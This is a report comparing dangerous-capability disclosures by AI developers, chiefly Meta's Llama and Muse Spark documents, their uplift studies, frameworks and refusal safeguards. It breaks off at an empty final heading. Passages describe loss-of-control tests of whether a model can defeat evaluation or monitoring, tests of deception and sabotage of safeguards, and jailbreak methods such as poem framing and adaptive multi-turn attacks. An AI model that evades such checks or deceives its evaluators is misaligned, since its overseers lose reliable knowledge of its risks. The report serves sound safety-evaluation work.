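# Dangerous-capability reporting by Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese frontier developers

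## What a report on dangerous capabilities contains and who promised to publish one

In dangerous-capability reporting, AI developers publish the results of tests of whether a new model could help cause severe harm. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely publish such results. Reporting varies widely among Meta (maker of the Llama and Muse models), xAI (Grok), the French company Mistral, and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai and Moonshot.

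The evidence comes from two kinds of document. A model card describes one model, and some developers call it a system card, a technical report or a preparedness report. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists the severe risks the company tests for and sets thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company will add safeguards or hold a model back. Readers need these thresholds to interpret the scores in a model card.

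Many of the models compared here are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, run them and alter them. The developer of such a model cannot recall it or enforce safeguards on it, so a mistake in testing is hard to fix after release.

### From threat model to release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. It starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and where an AI system would help them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the most common threat models. Good threat models are specific. For example, one of Meta's describes small groups of low or moderate skill who can reliably carry out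 complex laboratory work in biology.

Since evaluators cannot ask people to build a weapon, they then pick a stand-in task that draws on the same skill, such as finding out why a virology experiment failed. The final score's value depends heavily on how good the stand-in is.

The report next describes elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. Evaluators may give the model web search or a programming environment, allow it repeated attempts, or test a copy without its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites evidence that tool training, supporting software and step-by-step prompting can each raise a model's score enough to rival a much larger model's. Weak elicitation can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is. Other people will keep finding ways to improve an open-weight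 model's performance for years after release, so the standard calls for developers of such models to predict how performance may improve over the following 12 to 24 months.

The score needs a baseline, usually the result of human experts on the same questions. The developer compares both with its threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No benchmark measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether 40% on a virology test amounts to meaningful help. A report should include the reasoning behind that judgment, because it is the part outsiders most need to check. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, or hold it back.

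### Tests that answer a different question

Many model cards have a safety chapter that contains none of this. The most common substitute is a refusal test, which measures whether a model declines harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, presents the different kinds of test separately. According to its abstract, Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures don't measure what Beam could do for someone who had trained the refusals away. The safety chapter has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence.

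A model's refusals can be a poor guide to its capabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that on SPIKE-Bench, a test built around protein sequences generated by language models, refusal behaviour was a poor predictor of how risky the sequences were. Refusals can also hide ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) scored each refusal on a long-form virology test as zero, which is defensible but gives a model that could answer and refuses the same score as one that is unable to answer.

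Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or tries to sabotage its own safeguards. They are relevant to loss of control, but a model that rarely deceives in a test may still be capable of deception. Ordinary content-safety tests cover abuse, hate speech and sexual material involving children. These tests matter a great deal for a consumer product but don't measure weapons-related capabilities.

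An uplift study comes closest to measuring how much a model helps people cause harm. Researchers give people a harmful task, or a harmless substitute for one, and compare how well they do with and without the model. These studies are slow and costly, and for safety reasons researchers usually have to use a benign agent in place of the dangerous one. Most model cards rely on benchmarks instead.

### What the common benchmarks can show

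The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the easiest test to report in a model card, because it is public and a computer can mark it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They wanted to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any, so they collected questions on what they call its precursors, neighbours and components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

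The authors are frank about an asymmetry in the result. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order, so a high score does not prove danger. WMDP is thus mainly useful for ruling danger out, and models have largely outgrown that use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives these results, each with its 95% margin:

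| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

All four models score far above the 25% that guessing would earn, and none of the scores is low enough to be reassuring. Meta concluded that its model did no better than comparable open models, which is legitimate evidence about what one more release adds. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with its rivals can allow dangerous capabilities to rise across all models while each stays level with the rest. They also cite a finding that scores on WMDP's biology questions level off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions. The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

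Sources disagree on how many questions the WMDP test contains. Li and colleagues give 4,157, while *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), in a revised text, gives 3,668. If a card reports "WMDP: 85%" without a question count, readers can't tell which set the developer used.

The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and closer to laboratory practice. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, many of them based on images. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions within their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. This is stronger evidence than a WMDP score because it compares the model with practicing virologists. But nobody has shown that a novice given a correct answer about a failed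 cell culture can then grow the virus in a laboratory.

The human baseline needs as much scrutiny as the model's score. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out biological design tasks, notes that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. Its own experts were biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience, and their results varied widely. For the multiple-response tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. Tired or badly paid experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Some developers, including xAI, run a text-only version of the virology test, and a baseline from the version with images does not automatically apply to it.

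Cyber tests have an advantage over both because the model has to do something. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, so the result is a clear pass or fail. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must work its way through a simulated network of many machines. Success on a range is good evidence of real skill, but failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because failure may reflect poor tools or too little time. A challenge with a known solution also differs from a live target whose owner is watching.

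### STREAM as a yardstick

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to set out how much a model report must disclose before an outsider can judge a result. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before writing it. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or none. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, so a baseline published only in someone else's paper earns no points. Developers may withhold hazardous details without penalty if they show them to an independent body and that body vouches for them.

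The standard is a limited measure of a whole company. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and it does not fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model by hand. Several of its authors work for METR and SecureBio, which evaluate models themselves, so it reflects evaluators' views of what developers should disclose to them. A sceptical reader would still ask the questions it contains.

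An invented example shows the difference it makes. Suppose a developer runs a virology test and its model card contains one sentence:

> We tested the model for biological risk and found no significant risk.

Now suppose the same developer, with the same test and the same model, prints this instead:

> We are concerned about a small group with undergraduate science training trying to grow a known virus. Our advisers judge that such groups fail mostly at fixing experiments that go wrong, so we tested that skill. The test does not cover hands-on lab work. We used all 200 of its questions. Each lists several statements, and an answer earns a mark only if it picks every true one. Virologists at the University of Northfield wrote the questions, and two others checked each one. We tested the release version of the model and a copy without refusal training, ten times each, with a standard prompt,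 web search, no other tools and one answer per question. We tried no jailbreaks, since the copy did not refuse. The copy averaged 38% (95% confidence interval 32 to 44). The release version declined 70% of the questions and averaged 11% (7 to 15). Thirty virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited through two professional societies, averaged 24% (19 to 29). They had half an hour per question and could use the internet but not AI. We report averages because such a group would need consistent help. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score above the experts' average would count as reaching our threshold, and that a lower score would be evidence that the model had not reached it. The copy scored above that average, so we will offer the model only through our own servers, with a filter on biology questions.

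Twenty of the 28 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. The others concern open-ended answers and tests without a baseline. Applied to the two texts, they give roughly these grades:

| Group (points available) | Bare sentence | Full result | What the full result still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | 0 | 2 | A sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring (3) | 0 | 3 | |
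| Elicitation (3) | 0 | 2.5 | The prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on length and time |
| Model performance (3) | 0 | 3 | |
| Human baseline (3) | 0 | 2.5 | The experts' incentives and the time they actually took |
| Interpretation (5) | 0 | 1.5 | Other evidence, a forecast, the time staff had to weigh the results, any disagreement |
| Total (20) | 0 | 14.5 | |

The bare sentence fails even on interpretation because it states a conclusion but not what the developer did in response, which STREAM also calls for. A version between the two would be more troubling. If the developer had published only that its model scored 11% against the experts' 24%, the statement would be true, but readers would believe the opposite of what the test found.

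The example also shows why comparisons between companies need caution. A company that doesn't report a test may still have run it. In the first version, the developer did all the work but didn't publish it. A full report also doesn't mean that a model is safe. The long text earns its points by disclosing that the model crossed a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

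### What the leading developers publish

The three leading developers' system cards are much closer to the long text than the short one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers, including these three, as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a dozen pages on biology alone. It covers long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and it gives scores with human and AI baselines, thresholds for ruling a capability in or out, and results from versions of the model without refusal training. For cybersecurity it adds 23 private capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry and had SecureBio test it externally. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro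 was below its warning level for weapons but had crossed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. All three developers tied results to thresholds, and two of them published unfavorable results. But McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports, including examples from OpenAI and Anthropic, often omit basic details of method.

### What companies promised at Seoul

None of this was compulsory when the practice began. The closest thing to a common promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories voluntarily agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They would assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, set thresholds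 for intolerable risk, and explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The firm deadline applied only to the framework. For individual models, signatories promised to report capabilities and limitations publicly and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were to share those withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The text does not require a company to publish specific results, such as a virology score. A signatory with a framework and a thin model card may therefore have kept the letter of its promise, as may one that tested thoroughly but shared the results only with its government.

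The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen companies that signed commitments at the Seoul summit, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign there, although *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. DeepSeek later signed a similar set of commitments in China. Four more companies have since joined the Seoul list.

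The deadline was the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, in December, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. They included Meta and xAI but not Mistral or Zhipu, which had made the same promise.

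## Meta's Llama documents, 2023 to 2025

Meta was reporting on severe risks before the Seoul summit. Its reports became far more detailed between 2023 and 2024, then much less detailed in April 2025, two months after Meta published its safety framework.

### Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models

Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in July 2023. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes red-teaming by more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors. Their listed specialties include cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing, but not biology or chemistry. The paper covers severe risks in one sentence, which says that testers checked whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". The paper does not describe the tests or give any scores.

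The safety chapter does give numbers on other matters, such as truthfulness, toxicity and how often the models gave harmful answers. For example, testers of the smallest model at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew a harmful answer, and 0.45 after several rounds of retraining. Meta also had people rate the answers to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts.

The word "mitigated" applies only to the chat models, which Meta had tuned to avoid topics such as bioterrorism and cybercrime. Meta also released the pretrained models for download without that tuning, and advised their users to take extra precautions.

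Cybersecurity was the first area in which Meta published proper measurements. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) introduced a public set of tests and applied it to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average the models complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks and suggested insecure code 30% of the time. Neither figure measures how useful the models' help would be to an attacker.

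The first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, followed on 18 April 2024. In the model card, Meta described extensive red teaming and adversarial testing, and its use policy banned weapons development and malware. The same month, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested the larger Llama 3 model alongside GPT-4 and others in *CyberSecEval 2*. They added capability tests in which a model had to exploit a software flaw. Models that could code did better on these, but none was yet proficient.

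### The two uplift studies of July 2024

Three months later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on the whole family, reports two uplift studies, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical and biological weapons.

For the cyberattack study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone had an hour for each of two similarly difficult challenges on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. They could use the open internet for both challenges, and Llama 3 405B only for the second. The researchers recorded how many phases of an attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine, and how long each phase took.

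The main paper states only that neither novices nor experts gained significantly. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a companion paper by Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), gives the figures. With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases, and their time per phase changed by less than two minutes. No novice finished either challenge.

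The study found "no significant uplift", but it could have missed a smaller effect. Results varied so much between people that it could detect only large ones, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The novices' 22% gain may be noise, or it may be real help that 31 people were too few to confirm. Everyone also worked without the model first, so whatever they learned in that hour would make the model look more useful in the next. But some sessions may have run into participants' scheduled meetings, which would make it look less useful. Separate groups, one with the model and one without, would have avoided the practice effect.

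In the weapons study, Meta put participants in teams of two and gave each team six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. The plan had to cover acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

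Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds to reduce individual bias, and Meta combined their scores into one per plan. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

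This design is stronger than the cyber study's, and the elicitation was good for its time, but Meta disclosed less about the result. It did not publish the number of participants, the teams' scores or the margin of error. It reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and said that its sample was large enough. But it did not state the effect size it used, so a reader can't tell how much uplift the study could have missed. The exercise also tested only planning. A team with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory, and a model might help more there than it did with planning.

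Meta published more detail on how well the models could carry out cyberattacks by themselves. In a simulated ransomware attack, the 70-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts to break into a Windows machine with known vulnerabilities, and the 405-billion model made 23. They found open ports and network services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Wan and colleagues note that they did not try advanced prompting or better supporting software, either of which might have helped. In a phishing simulation with a language model as the victim, a language model judge rated 24% of the 70-billion model's attempts as successful and 14% of the 405-billion model's. Meta also reported that Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20% on small exploit challenges, even though this showed Llama was better at a skill an attacker would want.

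### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta (2025) published the Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, to honour the promise it made in Seoul. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that most companies set biological thresholds by capability, and also describes the alternative that Meta chose. A capability threshold is based on whether a model can do something, such as troubleshoot a virology experiment. Meta instead starts from a disaster it wants to prevent, works out how someone might cause it, and assesses how much the model would help.

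The framework names six such outcomes. Three concern cybersecurity:

- a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network
- automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them
- widespread economic damage from automated scams

The other three concern weapons:

- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill
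- the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people
- the development of biological weapons with new capabilities

For each disastrous outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios. Each scenario is an essential step toward that outcome, and testers can simulate it. Meta classifies the model by its contribution to those scenarios.

| Class | What puts a model in it | What Meta undertakes to do |
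|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable any scenario | Withhold it, limit access to a core research team, and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development, limit access to a few experts, and look for safeguards and remaining barriers to the disaster |

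Meta argues that this approach lasts longer than a list of capabilities, because models change quickly while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same. It also avoids holding back a model for knowing biology when that knowledge would not get anyone closer to a weapon. Both points are reasonable, but Meta concedes that evaluators cannot yet put a definitive number on uplift. Senior staff therefore decide a model's class after consulting experts, and outsiders can't work out the class from test scores alone.

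The assessment also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model. (Meta's 2026 successor to the framework instead uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute".) Uplift means improvement over existing resources, which Meta takes to include existing AI models. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same dangerous help, Meta's own model can count as providing no uplift. McCaslin and colleagues' warning about comparing models only with their rivals applies here too.

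Unusually, Meta's framework allows a model to leave the top risk class. If a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and investigates whether any other barrier would still prevent an attacker from causing the disaster. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and repeats the assessment, which can move the model down to High. Meta reasons that each scenario covers only some of the steps to a disaster, so completing it doesn't prove that the disaster is possible. That is logically sound, but it lets the company change its most serious threshold after a model has crossed it. The model still couldn't be released, because High also rules out release.

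### What the Llama 4 card reports

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. ConductAtlas, a website that compares platforms' terms, quotes the model card as naming three "critical risk areas": help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and enabling cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute recorded what Meta disclosed about the tests in a comparison that predates the one described above. On weapons, it found that Meta mentioned expert-designed evaluations and red teaming but gave no details. On cyberattacks, Meta wrote that it had evaluated Llama 4's ability to automate attacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows. The institute found no quantitative results in either area. The severe-risk tests took up about one page of the fourteen-and-a-half-page card.

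| | Llama 2 paper, 2023 | Llama 3.1 papers, 2024 | Llama 4 card, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | Unspecified tests | Six-hour planning exercise with a control group | Expert-designed evaluations and red teaming |
| Weapons figures | None | None, only a finding of no significant uplift | None |
| Cyber tests | Unspecified tests | 62-person uplift study, simulated ransomware attack, phishing simulation, exploit challenges | Tests of automated attacks, exploitation and harmful workflows |
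| Cyber figures | None | Results for each test | None |

The Llama 4 card omits most of the detail that allowed readers to criticize the 2024 results, including the study design. Readers of the Llama 3.1 papers can object, for example, that the novices' gain might be real, or that a written plan is not a weapon. Meta later published Maverick's WMDP scores, but only as a comparison for its Code World Model.

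The card's one small improvement on the earlier papers is that its three cyber topics closely resemble the framework's three cyber outcomes, which suggests that Meta had begun to organise its testing around the framework. But the card does not appear to report a classification under the framework. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported classifications under their own frameworks, but noted none for Meta.

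Since the framework forbids the release of a High model, Meta presumably judged Llama 4 to be Moderate, though it may instead have decided that the framework did not apply. The main text covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the glossary covers only those that exceed them, so a model that only matched them would meet just the first definition. Meta didn't break its own rules by leaving out Llama 4's class. In the framework, it says it plans to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and papers, but it doesn't promise to publish a model's class.

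### Testing a model whose safeguards anyone can remove

All these models have open weights, and Meta's Llama 3 licence expressly allows people to modify the models. Critics of open release therefore object that testing a model with its safeguards on is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker can train it to stop refusing.

For the phishing simulation, Wan and colleagues at Meta used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lacked the usual safety training, so that refusals would not mask ability. Their account of the cyber uplift study mentions no such version. This may not have mattered much, since the experts they quote complained about the quality of the model's advice rather than about refusals. The weapons study is more worrying, because safety training teaches a model to decline requests for help planning a biological attack, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not state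 whether the teams used a version without that training.

The same problem affects the step from High to Moderate in Meta's framework. Meta's examples of mitigation are fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, geographic blocks and staged release. Filters and geographic blocks work only while Meta or a cooperative host runs the model. Fine-tuning can't be relied on either, because anyone with their own copy can train the model again. The framework tells testers to account for the planned release and for tools an attacker might add. Read strictly, that should include testing a copy with its refusals removed, but the framework does not state this explicitly.

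Meta's best reply is that removing a model's safeguards releases nothing dangerous if the model offers no meaningful help beyond what people can already find online. The 2024 uplift studies were meant to show this. Wan and colleagues also argued that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than models already available to the public. This answers the objection as long as the tests measured the model's full ability. Readers need details of the tests to judge whether they did, and the Llama 4 card gives very few.

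Meta also treats safety as a property of the whole product. The Llama 4 card, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, states that models like Llama 4 "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and need additional guardrails. With Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Llama Guard 3 is useful to a company building a chatbot, but an attacker can run Llama 3.1 without it.

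Meta also argued for openness itself, saying in *Llama 2* that open release draws on the knowledge of the whole AI community and makes models better and safer. The Llama 3 card adds that openness leads to faster innovation and a bigger market. In February 2025, TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quoted the company as calling open-source AI "not optional". The framework accordingly has Meta weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below the critical threshold, including hard-to-quantify benefits to scientific research.

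The argument from scrutiny is strong, because outside researchers can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. They can also remove its refusals themselves, which they can't do to a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But they start work after the release, when Meta can no longer recall the model if they find something dangerous. The weights also don't show what Meta's own testers found before the release, or why Meta considered those findings acceptable.

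## Meta's Muse Spark reports, 2026

Meta let anyone download Llama 4 but disclosed little about its own tests of the model. It kept the weights of its next model, Muse Spark, private and published more than 150 pages on what its testers had found. Meta published two more reports within eleven weeks, and in the second of these it raised its rating of the model's cyber risk.

### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

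In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which still starts from the disasters the company wants to prevent. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta doesn't list disasters for loss of control, because it considers many of them impossible to foresee. Instead, it tests whether a model could defeat evaluation before release or monitoring in use, two safeguards that every developer relies on.

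Testers first examine a version of each Meta model without safeguards, and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. If the rating is above moderate, Meta adds safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. It may release the model only if that risk is moderate or lower. The director runs this process, and the Chief AI Officer must approve the release, but nobody outside Meta has to.

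| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Action at high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Action at critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Models covered | Unclear whether a model had to match or exceed the most advanced | Likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, as capable as a model already found dangerous without safeguards, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |
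| Publication | A plan to keep sharing relevant information | A report for each frontier release, with its risk levels |

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 rules already allowed Meta to release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, as Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported at the time. The change for critical models matters more. Meta previously had to stop developing them. It must still pause, but it may now resume once it has completed its risk assessments and shown, in its own judgment, that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

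Meta has also lowered the threshold for the upper levels. A model now only has to "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor, rather than "uniquely enable" it. Meta also now looks for disasters that nobody could bring about with existing tools *other than* general-purpose AI. Under the 2025 rules, a rival's equally dangerous model could make Meta's own look harmless, and this change should prevent that. The change is incomplete, however, because under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group still has access to existing AI models.

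Some of the new rules include numerical thresholds that outsiders can check. In cybersecurity, a model counts as moderate if it solves fewer than 75% of simple capture-the-flag challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that does better counts as high until it has undergone harder tests. For biology, Meta gives the example of requiring a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the dangerous requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get around its refusals. A model could give harmful answers to more than half of the requests when testers use these tricks and still pass, although Meta may require higher percentages for more capable models.

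Meta promises to publish each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". On 8 April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the Muse Spark report as part of that day's announcement. But the report is dated 28 April, so either Meta revised an earlier version or readers waited almost three weeks for it. Reports on Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 3 June and 9 July. Both announce the model's release in their opening summaries, which is only weak evidence that Meta published them around launch, since the April report has the same wording and may have come out late.

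### Chemical and biological risk

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* bases this rating on two sets of tests. The first covers knowledge and skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and includes the virology test described earlier and related tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. Another test, ProtocolQA, has models find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures.

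| Model | Virology (%) | Human pathogens (%) | Molecular biology (%) | ProtocolQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 49.7 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 87.3 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 51.9 | 60.9 | 52.0 | 93.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 64.3 | 48.0 | 89.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.6 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.1 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 64.7 |

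The scores for other companies' models come from the April report. Meta left out Anthropic's models because they refused too many of the questions.

The last row supplies a result missing from the Llama 4 card, which had no weapons scores. A year after releasing Maverick's weights, Meta reported that the model scored 26.1% on the virology test, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. If Meta used the same version of the questions as the experts, it had released an open-weight model that did slightly better than they did, and hadn't told its users.

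Muse Spark scored level with its rivals. Because such scores are only indirect evidence, Meta worked with Faculty, an AI company, on a second set of tests covering the steps at which real attackers are most likely to fail. These consisted of 15 tasks on chemical weapons, 16 on biological weapons and 13 on practical matters such as planning and secrecy. Testers used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, trained to refuse less, and added instructions to overcome the remaining refusals. They ran the tests on isolated computers because the questions were sensitive.

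Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. An answer that earned half the points counted as "possibly enabling" and one that earned 70% as "likely enabling". Muse Spark earned at least half the points on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 practical ones. The best of three unnamed open-weight models did so on 8, 9 and 12 respectively. A separate group of experts read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that, without safeguards, the model could make an attack easier.

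These scores could be too low or too high. The model had no web search or other tools, so Meta treats the scores as a lower limit. But the experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, and Meta left such mistakes out of the scoring, so an answer could earn 70% of the points and still fail in practice. The best open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own, which may have inflated its scores relative to other models.

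The high rating shows that the new rules had some effect. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little, because an open-weight model that anyone could download did about as well on these tasks. Instead, Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack. Notably, the listed tests do not include a controlled experiment with human participants like the one Meta ran for Llama 3.1.

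Meta kept the high rating for both later models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark in which several AI agents work on a problem together and reason for longer. This version improved on the virology and human-pathogen tests but not on molecular biology. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the largest changes in tasks where the model used biological software. For example, its score for redesigning DNA fragments to evade order screening rose from 54.1 to 63.2 out of 100. Meta judged that neither model introduced a new kind of chemical or biological risk.

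### The safeguards that allowed release

Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards, so Meta's decision to release it depended on them. Meta's published evidence is mostly about refusals. Meta reports that Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of BioTIER's 501 dangerous requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. Meta also tested these refusals with five standard attacks, such as hiding a request in a poem or a mock encyclopedia entry. Meta AI refused more than 90% of the requests under every attack, well above the 40% in the framework's example.

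All five attacks used fixed templates, but a determined person would change tactics after each refusal. In the same report, Meta also tested attackers that adapted over several turns, using many kinds of harmful requests. These attackers succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta ran that test on the model without the assistant's extra filters, so it doesn't show that Meta AI would have given away weapons advice. But it suggests that fixed attacks can make refusals seem more reliable than they are. Meta said it planned to investigate using adaptive attacks in its weapons tests but did not commit to adding them.

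The other safeguards include systems that detect persistent misuse and track a user's behaviour over time. Meta withholds the details to avoid helping people evade these systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check much of the argument for lowering the risk from high to moderate.

In Meta's July report, adaptive attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 0.5% of the time on what appears to be the same test. Part of this improvement may come from a change in the test, because the July report gives the original Muse Spark a rate of 25.2% rather than 44.6%. The original model's average on a set of biological design tasks also differs, at 46.2 in April and 39.2 in July. It is therefore better to compare models within one report where possible.

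### How the cyber finding moved

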